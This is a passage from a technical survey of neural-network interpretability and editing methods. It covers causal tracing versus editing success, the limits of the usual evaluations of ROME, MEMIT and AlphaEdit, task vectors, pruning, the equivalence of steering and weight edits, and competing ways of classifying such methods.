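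Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where the information passes through the model, but not necessarily where an edit would be effective. They still see some use in tracing, which helped to identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit, at least on average.

Later work mostly supports this distinction. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that confirmed the weak relationship on more models, and proposes choosing layers by their gradients. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that the trace for the Eiffel Tower's location peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. These are only a few examples, but such shifts are a serious problem for anyone using a trace to pick one layer.

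Tracing predicts editing success better in some other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream, another model of the same type. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better in places with stronger tracing effects. These studies compared layers or word positions, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts. A trace averaged over many facts can identify a good region to edit even if the trace for one fact doesn't show where to edit that fact.

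Some knowledge may not be local. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that knowledge of rules was spread over several ranges of layers, depending on the form the rule took in the prompt.

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, is also weak. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. Simple steering edits worked far better at 16 heads selected with probes than at random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They then tried 24 single heads chosen at random and found five where an edit worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model. None of the five had high probing accuracy. The experiment edited attention outputs rather than facts in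 MLP layers, but the same reasoning applies to ROME, where a successful edit at one location is little evidence that the fact is stored there until edits at other locations have been tested.

### What the usual tests miss

Most editing papers report whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual way of measuring the first two greatly overstates success. The researchers edited a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to correct answers it had got wrong, then tested it as an ordinary question-answering system. Six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

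The usual tests use teacher forcing, in which the model continues from the correct token after each prediction, so an early mistake can't affect the rest of the answer. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. To measure the effect of these choices, Yang and colleagues edited an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and made the test more realistic one step at a time. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

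| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| Continue from the model's own tokens | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 |
| Let the answer run until the model stops | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 |

The last change had the largest effect on all three methods. Edited models often produced the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly dated April Fools' Day to April 1st but added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Newer work has started to use stricter tests. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, makes free generation a core measure.

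An edit can also link the new answer to the subject without changing the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models still tended to answer "English". On one dataset, a Llama model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary prompts and 73.1% of negated ones.

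Liu and colleagues overstate this when they describe it as a collapse on all four of their datasets. On one of them, the Llama models gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. Their true-or-false test is stronger evidence. After MEMIT edits, a Qwen model completed 93.4% of the edited statements correctly on one dataset, but judged statements with only 37.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing.

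### Repeated edits

Anyone maintaining a deployed model would have to edit it many times. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a model edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT gradually loses earlier edits and other facts, and then a further edit can make it unusable. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, after 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of questions. FT-M averaged 40.5% but badly damaged answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, though no method in the batch comparison reached 30%.

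AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its main results at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the new answer had a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
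| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

Chance alone would give a score near 50%. Strangely, all four models fell to almost the same level, and GPT-J then recovered after 5,000 more edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that recovery is real or comes from the evaluation. But other tests also show damage. By 10,000 edits, the larger Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. The model's ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

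AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 at 2,000 edits, although it worked well on Qwen 2.5. One possible reason is that Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for. Even on the original models, text generated after editing was often incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan fixed one fault in the generation code, but the text was still incoherent, so they could not tell whether the code or the edits were responsible.

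Measures of edit success can miss this kind of damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested five pairings of a model with an editing method. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to chance on MMLU while showing perfect edit success. Even edited models that kept their general ability were harmed. When a retrieved document contradicted something they had learned, they were worse at choosing correctly between the two, even for facts that nobody had edited. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

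*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to a matrix's dominant singular directions, those along which it has the strongest effect. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and the model's general ability declines as this happens. Protecting the directions improved several editing methods in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

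Another approach abandons small, local changes. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model on stories that explain the new fact and on questions that require reasoning with it. Over five successive batches of edits, performance on earlier batches fell only modestly, and MMLU performance did not fall. Five batches are a much milder test than thousands of separate edits, but the result suggests that some ways of changing weights may avoid the failures of ROME and its successors.

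### Task vectors

Task vectors change all of a model's weights at once, without locating anything. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a model on a task and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

They then add a scaled version to a model with the same architecture:

θ_new = θ + λτ

Adding the scaled task vector λτ to the original model's weights reproduces the fine-tuned model when λ = 1. A negative λ should make the model worse at the task, and adding task vectors for several tasks should improve it at each of them. Researchers choose λ by testing different values on held-out data.

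Ilharco and colleagues made GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Training directly against the toxic comments also removed toxic outputs, but it raised perplexity above 10 billion. Subtracting a random vector had almost no effect, so the result depended on the vector's direction.

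For image classifiers, adding two task vectors preserved an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and the best combination for all eight tasks preserved 91.2%. Task vectors can also be combined by analogy. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled examples, Ilharco and colleagues started with a vector for Amazon sentiment, added one for the language of Yelp reviews and subtracted one for the language of Amazon reviews. This raised a small model's accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for training on labelled Yelp reviews.

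All of this assumes that the effects of weight changes combine roughly linearly. In the two-unit network, suppose one task raises the weight from x1 to h2 from 1 to 2, and another raises the output weight on h2 from 2 to 3. On input A, the first change adds 6 to the output and the second adds 2. Together they add 11, not 8, because one weight multiplies the result of the other. If we scale both changes by 0.1, they add 0.6 and 0.2 separately and 0.83 together, much closer to the linear sum of 0.8. Subtracting a change also may not reverse its effect. Subtracting the first change switches h2 off and lowers the output by 4, not 6.

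Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, which may explain why they interfere so little. The vectors furthest from perpendicular were those for similar tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and house numbers. Interference is still a problem, and *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) notes that methods for combining task vectors still fall short of their potential.

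### Pruning as interpretation

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole units. Engineers mainly use it to make models smaller, but it can also show which parts of a network are necessary for a task. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero. In the output layer of the two-unit network, it would remove the weight of 1 on h1 before the weight of 2 on h2.

This ignores how active each unit is. Methods such as Wanda, from 2023, multiply the size of each weight by the typical size of its input:

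score = |w|·√(Σ a²)

Here a is the activation that the weight multiplies, and the sum runs over a set of sample inputs. For A and B, the score is 1·√(4² + 4²) = 5.7 for the weight on h1 and 2·√(2² + 0²) = 4 for the weight on h2. Pruning by activation statistics therefore removes the weight on h2 first. This does less harm because it lowers only the output on A, by 4, while removing the weight on h1 would lower both outputs by 4.

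Relevance scores lead to the same choice. Under the ε rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, h1 receives 4 on both inputs, while h2 receives 4 on A and 0 on B, so their average relevances are 4 and 2.

Removing the weight on h2 leaves the network with f = ReLU(x1 + x2), which gives 4 on both A and B. The order of the inputs no longer affects the output for any inputs, so pruning has identified the weight that made the output depend on order. Checking this requires testing the pruned network without further training, because the remaining weights could otherwise learn to compensate for the missing one.

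The results depend on the sample, as with most methods that use activations. If the sample contained only B, h2 would score zero by either measure and look unnecessary. Redundancy can also make a part look unnecessary. As with the OR unit in the patching example, removing one of two interchangeable parts changes nothing, even if the original network used both.

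## When changing activations and changing weights are the same operation

Pruning the output weight on h2 makes the two-unit network output 4 on both A and B. Setting h2 to zero on every run, leaving the weights unchanged, gives the same outputs on A, B and every other input. This is because h2 affects the output only through the product 2·h2, which is zero if either the output weight (2) or h2 is set to zero. In a larger network, zeroing a hidden unit has the same effect as deleting all its outgoing weights.

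Changing the weights can therefore reproduce some activation changes exactly and others only approximately. The difference usually depends on how the activation change varies with the input.

### Changes that fold exactly into the weights

A linear layer computes y = Wx + b. Adding a steering vector v to its output at strength α gives

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

which is the same layer with a different bias. If the steering happens just before the layer, the bias changes by αWv instead. In the two-unit network, adding 1 to h2 therefore amounts to giving the output a bias of 2.

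Replacing a unit with its average, a common alternative to zeroing it, combines both cases. The average of h2 over A and B is 1, so the replacement has the same effect as deleting the weight on h2 and adding 2 to the output bias. The network then outputs 6 on both inputs.

Changing a bias affects every token, so it is equivalent only to steering applied at every token. Many recent language models also have no biases in these layers. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset can't be absorbed into the weights. That is true of the weight matrices, but a developer can add a bias to the layer and store the offset there.

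Projecting out a direction needs no bias. Let d be any direction of length 1 and let z be the input to the matrix W, so that the layer's output is h = Wz. Then

h − d(d·h) = Wz − ddᵀWz = (W − ddᵀW)z

For example, the first matrix of the two-unit network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). With d = (0.6, 0.8), the edited matrix has rows (0.16, 1.12) and (−0.12, −0.84), and on input A it produces (1.6, −1.2). The original matrix produces (4, 2) on the same input, and projecting d out of those values before the ReLU also gives (1.6, −1.2).

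Glass and colleagues remove a direction d from the whole residual stream by subtracting ddᵀW from every matrix W that writes to it, including the token embedding. The stream is a sum, so it has no component along d if none of its terms has one. Adding a multiple of ddᵀW instead strengthens the direction. This only scales the component along d that is already there, so unlike a steering vector, it can't introduce a missing feature.

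Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the general rule. An affine change, h′ = Mh + c, folds exactly into the linear layer that produced h:

W′ = MW, b′ = Mb + c

For steering, M is the identity matrix, and for projection, M = I − ddᵀ. LEACE is also affine, and in the earlier four-input example it replaces (h1, h2) with (h2 + 1, h2). Changing the output weights from (1, 2) to (0, 3) and the output bias from 0 to 1 has the same effect on the output.

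The rule requires a matrix next to where the change is made. Zhu and Khalili point out that the residual stream's skip path, which carries earlier contributions past each layer unchanged, has no such matrix. A constant can still be added to the bias of a layer that writes to the stream, because the stream is a sum. But a projection at only one point in the stream generally has to run as a separate step.

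A single edited network can reproduce one activation patch, but not a whole experiment with different source inputs. Copying h2 from A into the run on B has the same effect as deleting h2's output weight and adding 4 to the output bias. A different source input would need a different bias.

### Where the input makes a difference

The edit that protected B in the previous section raised the output weight on h2 from 2 to 3. The table compares that edit with adding 1 to h2, either before or after the ReLU.

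| Change | Output on A | Output on B | Output on (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Add 1 to h2 after the ReLU | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Raise the output weight on h2 to 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Add 1 to x1 − x2, before the ReLU | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Changing a weight matrix by ΔW adds ΔW·h to the layer's output, so the shift depends on the activation h. The weight edit adds 2 to the output on input A, where h2 is 2, and nothing on input B, where h2 is 0. A fixed vector added after the ReLU raises the output by 2 on both inputs.

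A fixed vector's effect can still vary with the input if the vector passes through a nonlinear function. Adding 1 before the ReLU doesn't change the output on B, because x1 − x2 only rises from −2 to −1 and the ReLU still outputs 0. The outputs on A and B therefore match those of the weight edit, but the two edited networks differ on the third input, so they compute different functions. Shih and colleagues make the related point about steering that reaching the same answer doesn't show that a model did the same computation.

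Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use this dependence on the input to turn steering vectors into rank-one weight edits. If u is the output direction and k the input direction, an edit of strength λ shifts a component's output by

λ·(k·h)·u

They point u along the steering vector v and k along Wᵀv, so the edit is a multiple of vvᵀW, the same form that Glass and colleagues use for amplification and removal. The product k·h is then proportional to how much the component already writes along v on that input. The strength of the edit differs for each attention head and MLP neuron, and is zero for those whose average output barely aligns with v.

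When performance on other tasks was matched, the edited models beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. But the edits also target selected components, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of making the change depend on the input.

### One formula and a shared trade-off

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one formula:

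h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)·h + (b + m₂Δb)

Fine-tuning a layer changes both W and b, LoRA changes W by the product of two thin matrices, and steering changes only b. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of these changes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 has about 66,000, and the full matrix has almost 17 million.

To compare the three, Xu and colleagues measure preference and utility separately. Preference is the model's leaning towards a concept, and utility is its ability to produce a sensible answer whichever way it leans. For each question, they take one answer that shows the concept and a matched answer that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

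preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose steering changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.018 and 0.002. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20, because the first answer is now nine times as likely as the second instead of three times. Utility falls from −3.18 to −3.89, because the model is now less likely to give either answer. Utility is a rather strict measure, since it also falls when a model switches to a third, equally good answer.

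Xu and colleagues varied the strength of all three kinds of change in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on tests of psychopathy, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. The curves had much the same shape for all three. Preference rose almost linearly at first, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as the change grew in either direction.

Their explanation is that training leaves a model able to process activations from a limited region, which they call a manifold. A small push along a concept direction mainly changes preference, but a large one takes the activation out of that region and makes the rest of the network less reliable. They model this with a factor D(m) that shrinks as the activation moves away from the region:

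preference = (αm + β)·D(m) + c

utility = β′·D(m) + c′

These formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But D(m) has three adjustable constants for positive strengths and three more for negative ones, and the preference formula has nine in all. Such a flexible formula could fit many smooth curves, so the good fit is weak evidence for the manifold explanation, and the finding that the curves share a shape is better supported.

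Xu and colleagues also trained each kind of change with the same objective, which rewards preference and is meant to preserve utility. The table gives the overall AxBench score, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Change | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Trained LoRA | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Trained layer weights | 1.62 | 1.43 |

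The trained vector did as well as the trained weight changes and far better than the difference of means. In this comparison, the method for finding the change mattered more than whether the change was made to a bias or a matrix. The comparison covered only ten concepts, so small gaps between the trained versions mean little.

### What steering before the MLP leaves out

Steering and fine-tuning can also be compared through their effects when both are small. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, do this with a first-order expansion, the same kind of approximation that attribution patching uses. For a simple MLP with output W₂·φ(W₁h), write m for the hidden activations φ(W₁h) and D for the diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ. The two changes in output are approximately

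steering the input: W₂·D·W₁·Δh

fine-tuning: W₂·D·ΔW₁·h + ΔW₂·m

Steering before the MLP matches the first fine-tuning term if W₁·Δh equals ΔW₁·h. It produces nothing that corresponds to the second term, ΔW₂·m, which comes from the change to the MLP's second matrix. The same is true for the gated MLPs in most current models. Steering after the MLP can add ΔW₂·m directly.

Adila and colleagues steer after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream, which lets them imitate changes to attention as well as to the MLP. Their main method adds a shift of the form U·V·h at every layer, where h is the activation, V compresses it to eight numbers, and U expands them again. This is steering in a broad sense, because the shift depends on the input, and U and V are trained parameters.

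On six benchmarks and four models, the method trained at most 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and its average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning's. Fixed vectors trained at every layer fell 1.7 to 4.7 points short, though they used even fewer parameters. LoRA did worse than the new method on the two smallest models, but on Qwen 3 4B it scored 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, while the new method scored 0.9 below.

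Weight changes and steering can together express functions that neither can express alone. For example, a block computes x + ReLU(x), where x is the skip path and ReLU(x) is the MLP. Reweighting the MLP gives x + a·ReLU(x), and steering by multiplying the block's output gives b·(x + ReLU(x)). The target is 2x + ReLU(x), which is 3 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1. With the weight change alone, the output at x = −1 is −1 for every a. Multiplying the output by 1.5 matches the target at x = 1 but gives −1.5 at x = −1. Using both, with a = 0.5 and b = 2, gives the target exactly.

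Training both kinds of change at once didn't automatically produce this benefit, because the two tended to learn the same thing. Adila and colleagues therefore forced them to write in perpendicular directions. They report gains of up to 3.8 points over either method alone, which matches a small Llama model's rise from 84.7% to 88.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

That comparison uses a rank-8 LoRA with far fewer parameters than the joint method. A rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the joint method, already reached 88.4%. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, joint training beat the larger LoRA five times, by at most 0.6 points, and lost by 5 points in one case. The algebra shows that the combination is more expressive, but these results don't show much practical gain from it.

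Adila and colleagues note that their theory may fail for large changes, and that their experiments don't separate the benefit of the steering location from the benefit of steering every layer. They also didn't comprehensively study side effects or the computing resources needed to run the method.

### Translating between weights and steering vectors

Two papers from October 2026 attempt the translation in opposite directions. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with a LoRA that produces some behaviour and turn it into a steering vector. They scale the weight change by a number s, calculate how fast a layer's activations change as s rises from zero, and average the result over many prompts:

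v = average over prompts of ∂h/∂s, at s = 0

The translation has two sources of error. The activations may not change linearly with s, and the average discards differences between prompts. The second alone produces wrong outputs in the two-unit network. If the output weight on h2 goes from 2 to 3 as s goes from 0 to 1, the output rises at a rate of h2, which is 2 on A and 0 on B. The average rate is 1, so the translated vector produces 9 on A and 5 on B, while the weight edit produces 10 and 4.

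Kunda and colleagues tested three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and ornate language), alone and in combination. They made steering vectors with two methods of merging LoRAs. The merged LoRAs produced the intended styles 78.2% of the time with one method and 79.9% with the other. The corresponding vectors did so 42.6% and 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method.

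Those vectors acted at one layer, whereas the merged LoRAs changed every layer. Steering all layers narrowed the gap considerably on Qwen and slightly on Gemma, but widened it on Mistral.

| Model | Merged weights | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 42.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 32.0% | 34.3% |

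On Mistral and Gemma, the all-layer vectors produced analogies only 0.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% and 61.5% for the merged weights. These weight changes evidently do much that the fixed vectors don't reproduce.

Going the other way can be exact. Zhu and Khalili train a quadratic probe, which scores a concept from products of activations as well as from the activations themselves:

score = hᵀPh + w·h + b

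Here P is a symmetric matrix. Steering along the gradient of the score gives h′ = h + α(2Ph + w), so the direction depends on h. The change is still affine, so it folds into a neighbouring matrix and adds no work when the model runs. Zhu and Khalili prove that steering along the gradient of a smooth probe is affine only if the probe is quadratic or simpler.

They also replaced the varying direction with its average to check whether the dependence on h mattered. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, Llama 2 7B gave true answers 41.6% of the time with the varying direction and 38.6% with the average one, compared with 38.1% for an ordinary linear probe and 39.5% for a difference of means. The improvement from the varying direction was small, and it disappeared when the direction no longer depended on the input.

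### What the boundary between the families marks

Latent manipulation and weight-based methods differ in where a change is stored and how it depends on the input, but they can have the same effect. For example, adding a constant steering vector can produce the same function as editing a bias. Two weight edits can also behave very differently from each other.

Where a change is stored still matters in practice. Ostermann and colleagues list reversibility as an advantage of steering, since a developer can switch it off or adjust its strength without altering the model. A model with edited weights runs on standard software with no extra computation, but any later training could alter the edit.

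Glass and colleagues tested whether further fine-tuning undoes a weight edit that amplified a direction for brevity. Across five models, the edit shortened the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and fine-tuning on general instructions then raised it to 68.6. Three Llama models kept the full effect, but SOLAR went from 72.1 tokens back to 128.2, slightly above its original length. In all their experiments, including others on refusal, fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights. The old behaviour can therefore return while the edit stays in place, so finding the edit in the weights does not show that it still works, and the model has to be tested again.

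Researchers should count results from exactly equivalent interventions as one piece of evidence. If zeroing a unit damages a behaviour, for example, pruning its outgoing weights will do the same damage, so the second result doesn't confirm the first.

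## How the division sorts methods, and how other surveys sort them

Poupart's two criteria, the data a method uses and the objects it produces, usually point to the same family. By either criterion, saliency is an attribution method and a linear probe is a latent method. But the criteria point to different families for ROME, which uses activations and gradients to produce an edited weight matrix.

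### Methods that fit awkwardly

Poupart describes the three families in prose and also lists 27 entries in a summary table. The two don't always agree.

| Method | Data it uses | What it produces | Family in the prose | Family in the summary table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | Gradients with respect to the input | A synthetic input | Attribution | Attribution |
| Maximally activating samples | Activations over a dataset | A list of examples | Attribution | Latent |
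| Attention maps | Attention weights, which are activations | Scores for tokens | Attribution | Latent |
| ROME | Activations and gradients | An edited weight matrix | Latent | Weights |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations over a dataset | A small separate network | Latent | Weights |
| Relevance-based pruning | Relevance scores | A smaller model | Weights | Weights |

Activation maximisation searches for an input that makes a chosen unit as active as possible. For h2 in the two-unit network, we could start at input A and follow the gradient of h2, which is (1, −1). Adding this gradient once changes the input from (3, 1) to (4, 0) and raises h2 from 2 to 4. A saliency map for h2 would show the same gradient, which is a reason to call the method attribution. But the method produces a new input, not a set of scores, so judged by its product alone it belongs to none of the three families.

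Maximally activating samples address the same question. They are found by searching a dataset for the inputs on which the unit is most active. Of the eight entries under latent manipulation, four only read activations (maximally activating samples, attention maps, probes and concept activation vectors), and the other four change them.

The summary table classifies ROME and pruning by what they produce, but attention maps by the data they use. Sparse autoencoders are hard to classify even by what they produce, because training produces weights for the autoencoder and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

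Poupart also calls weight-based methods "data-independent", but five of the six entries in the library's table need sample inputs: ROME, sparse autoencoders, transcoders and both pruning methods. The sixth, the task vector, can be computed from weights alone once someone has fine-tuned the model on data. The description fits query-key circuits better, but the table doesn't include them.

Attribution patching is also hard to classify. It measures the sensitivity of an output to an intermediate representation, which Poupart's definition of attribution includes. Yet Poupart discusses AtP\*, the improved version, under latent manipulation and proposes adding it to that part of the library, although AtP\* only estimates the effects of patches.

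The group sizes don't mean much either, because each entry is a cited paper. Six of the 13 attribution entries are on layer-wise relevance propagation and its variants, and occlusion has no entry because the library doesn't implement it.

### The three families side by side

| | Attribution | Latent manipulation | Weight-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Gradients, relevance or changes in a chosen output | Activations at chosen layers | Parameters, often with activations as a guide |
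| Changes | Nothing in the model, though removal methods alter the input | Nothing for probes; activations for patching, steering and erasure | Nothing for circuit reading; parameters for editing and pruning |
| Data | At least one input, often with a baseline | Labelled examples for a probe, two inputs for a patch | None for the simplest circuit reading; otherwise sample inputs, facts to edit or a training set |
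| One input or many | Usually one | One pair for a patch; many for a probe or steering vector | Many, although a connection may be inactive on a given input |
| Main assumption | Contributions can be divided among parts | Concepts correspond to directions, and the network can process altered activations normally | Structure in the parameters holds across inputs |
| Typical failure | Scores that don't predict the effect of a change | Finding information the model doesn't use, or creating activations no input would produce | Finding connections that have no effect, or making edits that alter unrelated outputs |

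Methods in the same family can differ in how strong their evidence is. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates the causal evidence from probing as weak and the evidence from patching and ablation as strong, although all three are latent methods. It rates gradient methods as moderate, but that rating covers a wide range. Attribution patching, a gradient method, predicted the results of real patching almost perfectly for some components of GPT-2 models and hardly at all for others.

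### Dividing by part, evidence or purpose

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, divides methods by the part of the network they help to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. Within each part, it separates methods that train a network to be easier to interpret from those that researchers apply after training. Räuker and colleagues sort by part first because they are writing for engineers, who they think usually care more about how a technique operates on a network than about when someone applies it. They acknowledge that this order separates some related methods.

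Their "weights" category has little in common with Poupart's. It covers continual learning, in which some weights specialise in particular tasks, and masks that show which weights a task needs. They discuss fact editing in the category for individual neurons instead. The survey excludes attribution to inputs but includes attribution to neurons, so it covers only part of Poupart's attribution family.

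Barez and colleagues divide methods by the claims they support. To count as mechanistic, an analysis must examine the model's internals and use interventions to establish cause and effect. An ordinary probe meets only the first condition, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if a researcher changes the activations along the probe's direction and measures the result. The same tool can therefore fall into either category, which would be inconvenient in a software library but suits a survey meant to assess how much a result should reassure someone about a model's safety.

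Zhang and colleagues instead divide methods by purpose. Locating methods find the components responsible for a behaviour, and steering methods change those components to improve the model. Zhang and colleagues count activation patching as a locating method, while Barez and colleagues treat it as a standard example of an intervention. Gradient methods also count as locating, whether they score inputs, activations or parameters, so the locating category includes methods from all three of Poupart's families.

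This division suggests a sequence in which researchers first locate a component and then steer it. The evidence that locating helps is mixed. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from an AI system, which located attention heads that help Pythia models distinguish facts from another person's beliefs. The system confirmed the heads' role by setting them to zero, then amplified the ones that suited each question. The net gain in accuracy fell as the models grew, from 15.3% with 410 million parameters to 8.8% with 1 billion and 3.5% with 2.8 billion. Hints in the prompt raised accuracy by at most 3.1%.

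### Dividing by technique or software

Mechanist chooses its own experiments, so it needs a guide to the available methods. Wang and colleagues gave it a library of 32 methods in eleven families:

- vocabulary projection, which translates activations into likely output tokens
- magnitude analysis, which ranks components by the size of their weights or activations
- representation and parameter analysis
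- probing
- feature dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders
- gradient detection
- causal attribution, which includes patching and ablation
- circuit discovery
- SHAP
- neural feature learning, which studies the directions a trained network emphasises
- methods specific to models that handle both images and text

Wang and colleagues group steering vectors and task vectors under "representation and parameter analysis" because both are used to test whether adding a direction is enough to change a behaviour. Poupart separates them because steering vectors change activations and task vectors change weights. Wang and colleagues' grouping makes sense because the two kinds of change are often equivalent.

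Other placements are harder to defend. Relevance patching is listed under gradient detection, while attribution patching, which it modifies, is listed under causal attribution. SHAP is the only method in its family, and the last family is defined by type of model rather than by technique. These overlaps may do little harm to an AI system looking up a method, because each method comes with its own code, instructions and common failures.

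Wang and colleagues asked Mechanist to test claims from 16 papers without seeing the papers. Human experts scored its work about 9% to 13% higher than that of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on each of four criteria. In one case, Mechanist used the specialised method that a steering experiment required, while Claude Code substituted a more common one. This suggests the method library helped, but the two systems also differed in other ways, so the result is weak evidence for this particular division into eleven families.

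Poché and colleagues divide existing software for language models into attribution libraries and mechanistic interpretability libraries. They divide the mechanistic libraries by task: splitting a model to reach its activations, learning concepts, interpreting concepts, and benchmarking. Their own library, INTERPRETO, has one module for attribution and another for concepts, but none for editing weights. It treats a sparse autoencoder as one of several ways to learn concepts from activations, alongside simpler options such as clustering or using individual neurons. For someone who wants to know what a model represents, sparse autoencoders fit more naturally among these concept methods than in a package for weights.

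### Faults that classifications share

Disagreements like these are older than the current methods. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers and found that they often presented overlapping categories as if each method could belong to only one. The papers also classified the same methods differently. One classified integrated gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with reference values, as perturbation-based. Another classified integrated gradients as perturbation-based and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the network's structure.

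In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten classifications and found redundancies, gaps or inconsistencies in every one. Six methods appeared in more than one classification, and four of them were classified in conflicting ways. Some classifications also mixed criteria. For example, one listed "hidden semantics", which concerns the part of a model under study, alongside "rules", which concerns the form of an explanation. A method that extracts rules from hidden units would belong in both categories.

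Poupart's criterion has a similar problem because it combines how a method works with what it produces. Speith proposes recording these as separate dimensions and allowing more than one answer in each. ROME would then be recorded as using activations and gradients and producing weights, with no need to choose between families. But a scheme with many dimensions no longer gives a quick overview, and Speith mentions one with more than 30.

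Søgaard sorts methods along two dimensions. A method is global if it fits something to a sample of data, as a probe does, and local otherwise. It is also forward or backward, depending on which kind of pass produces its explanations. This scheme is more precise than most of the older ones, but it separates methods that answer the same question, such as those for training-data attribution.

### Training-data attribution

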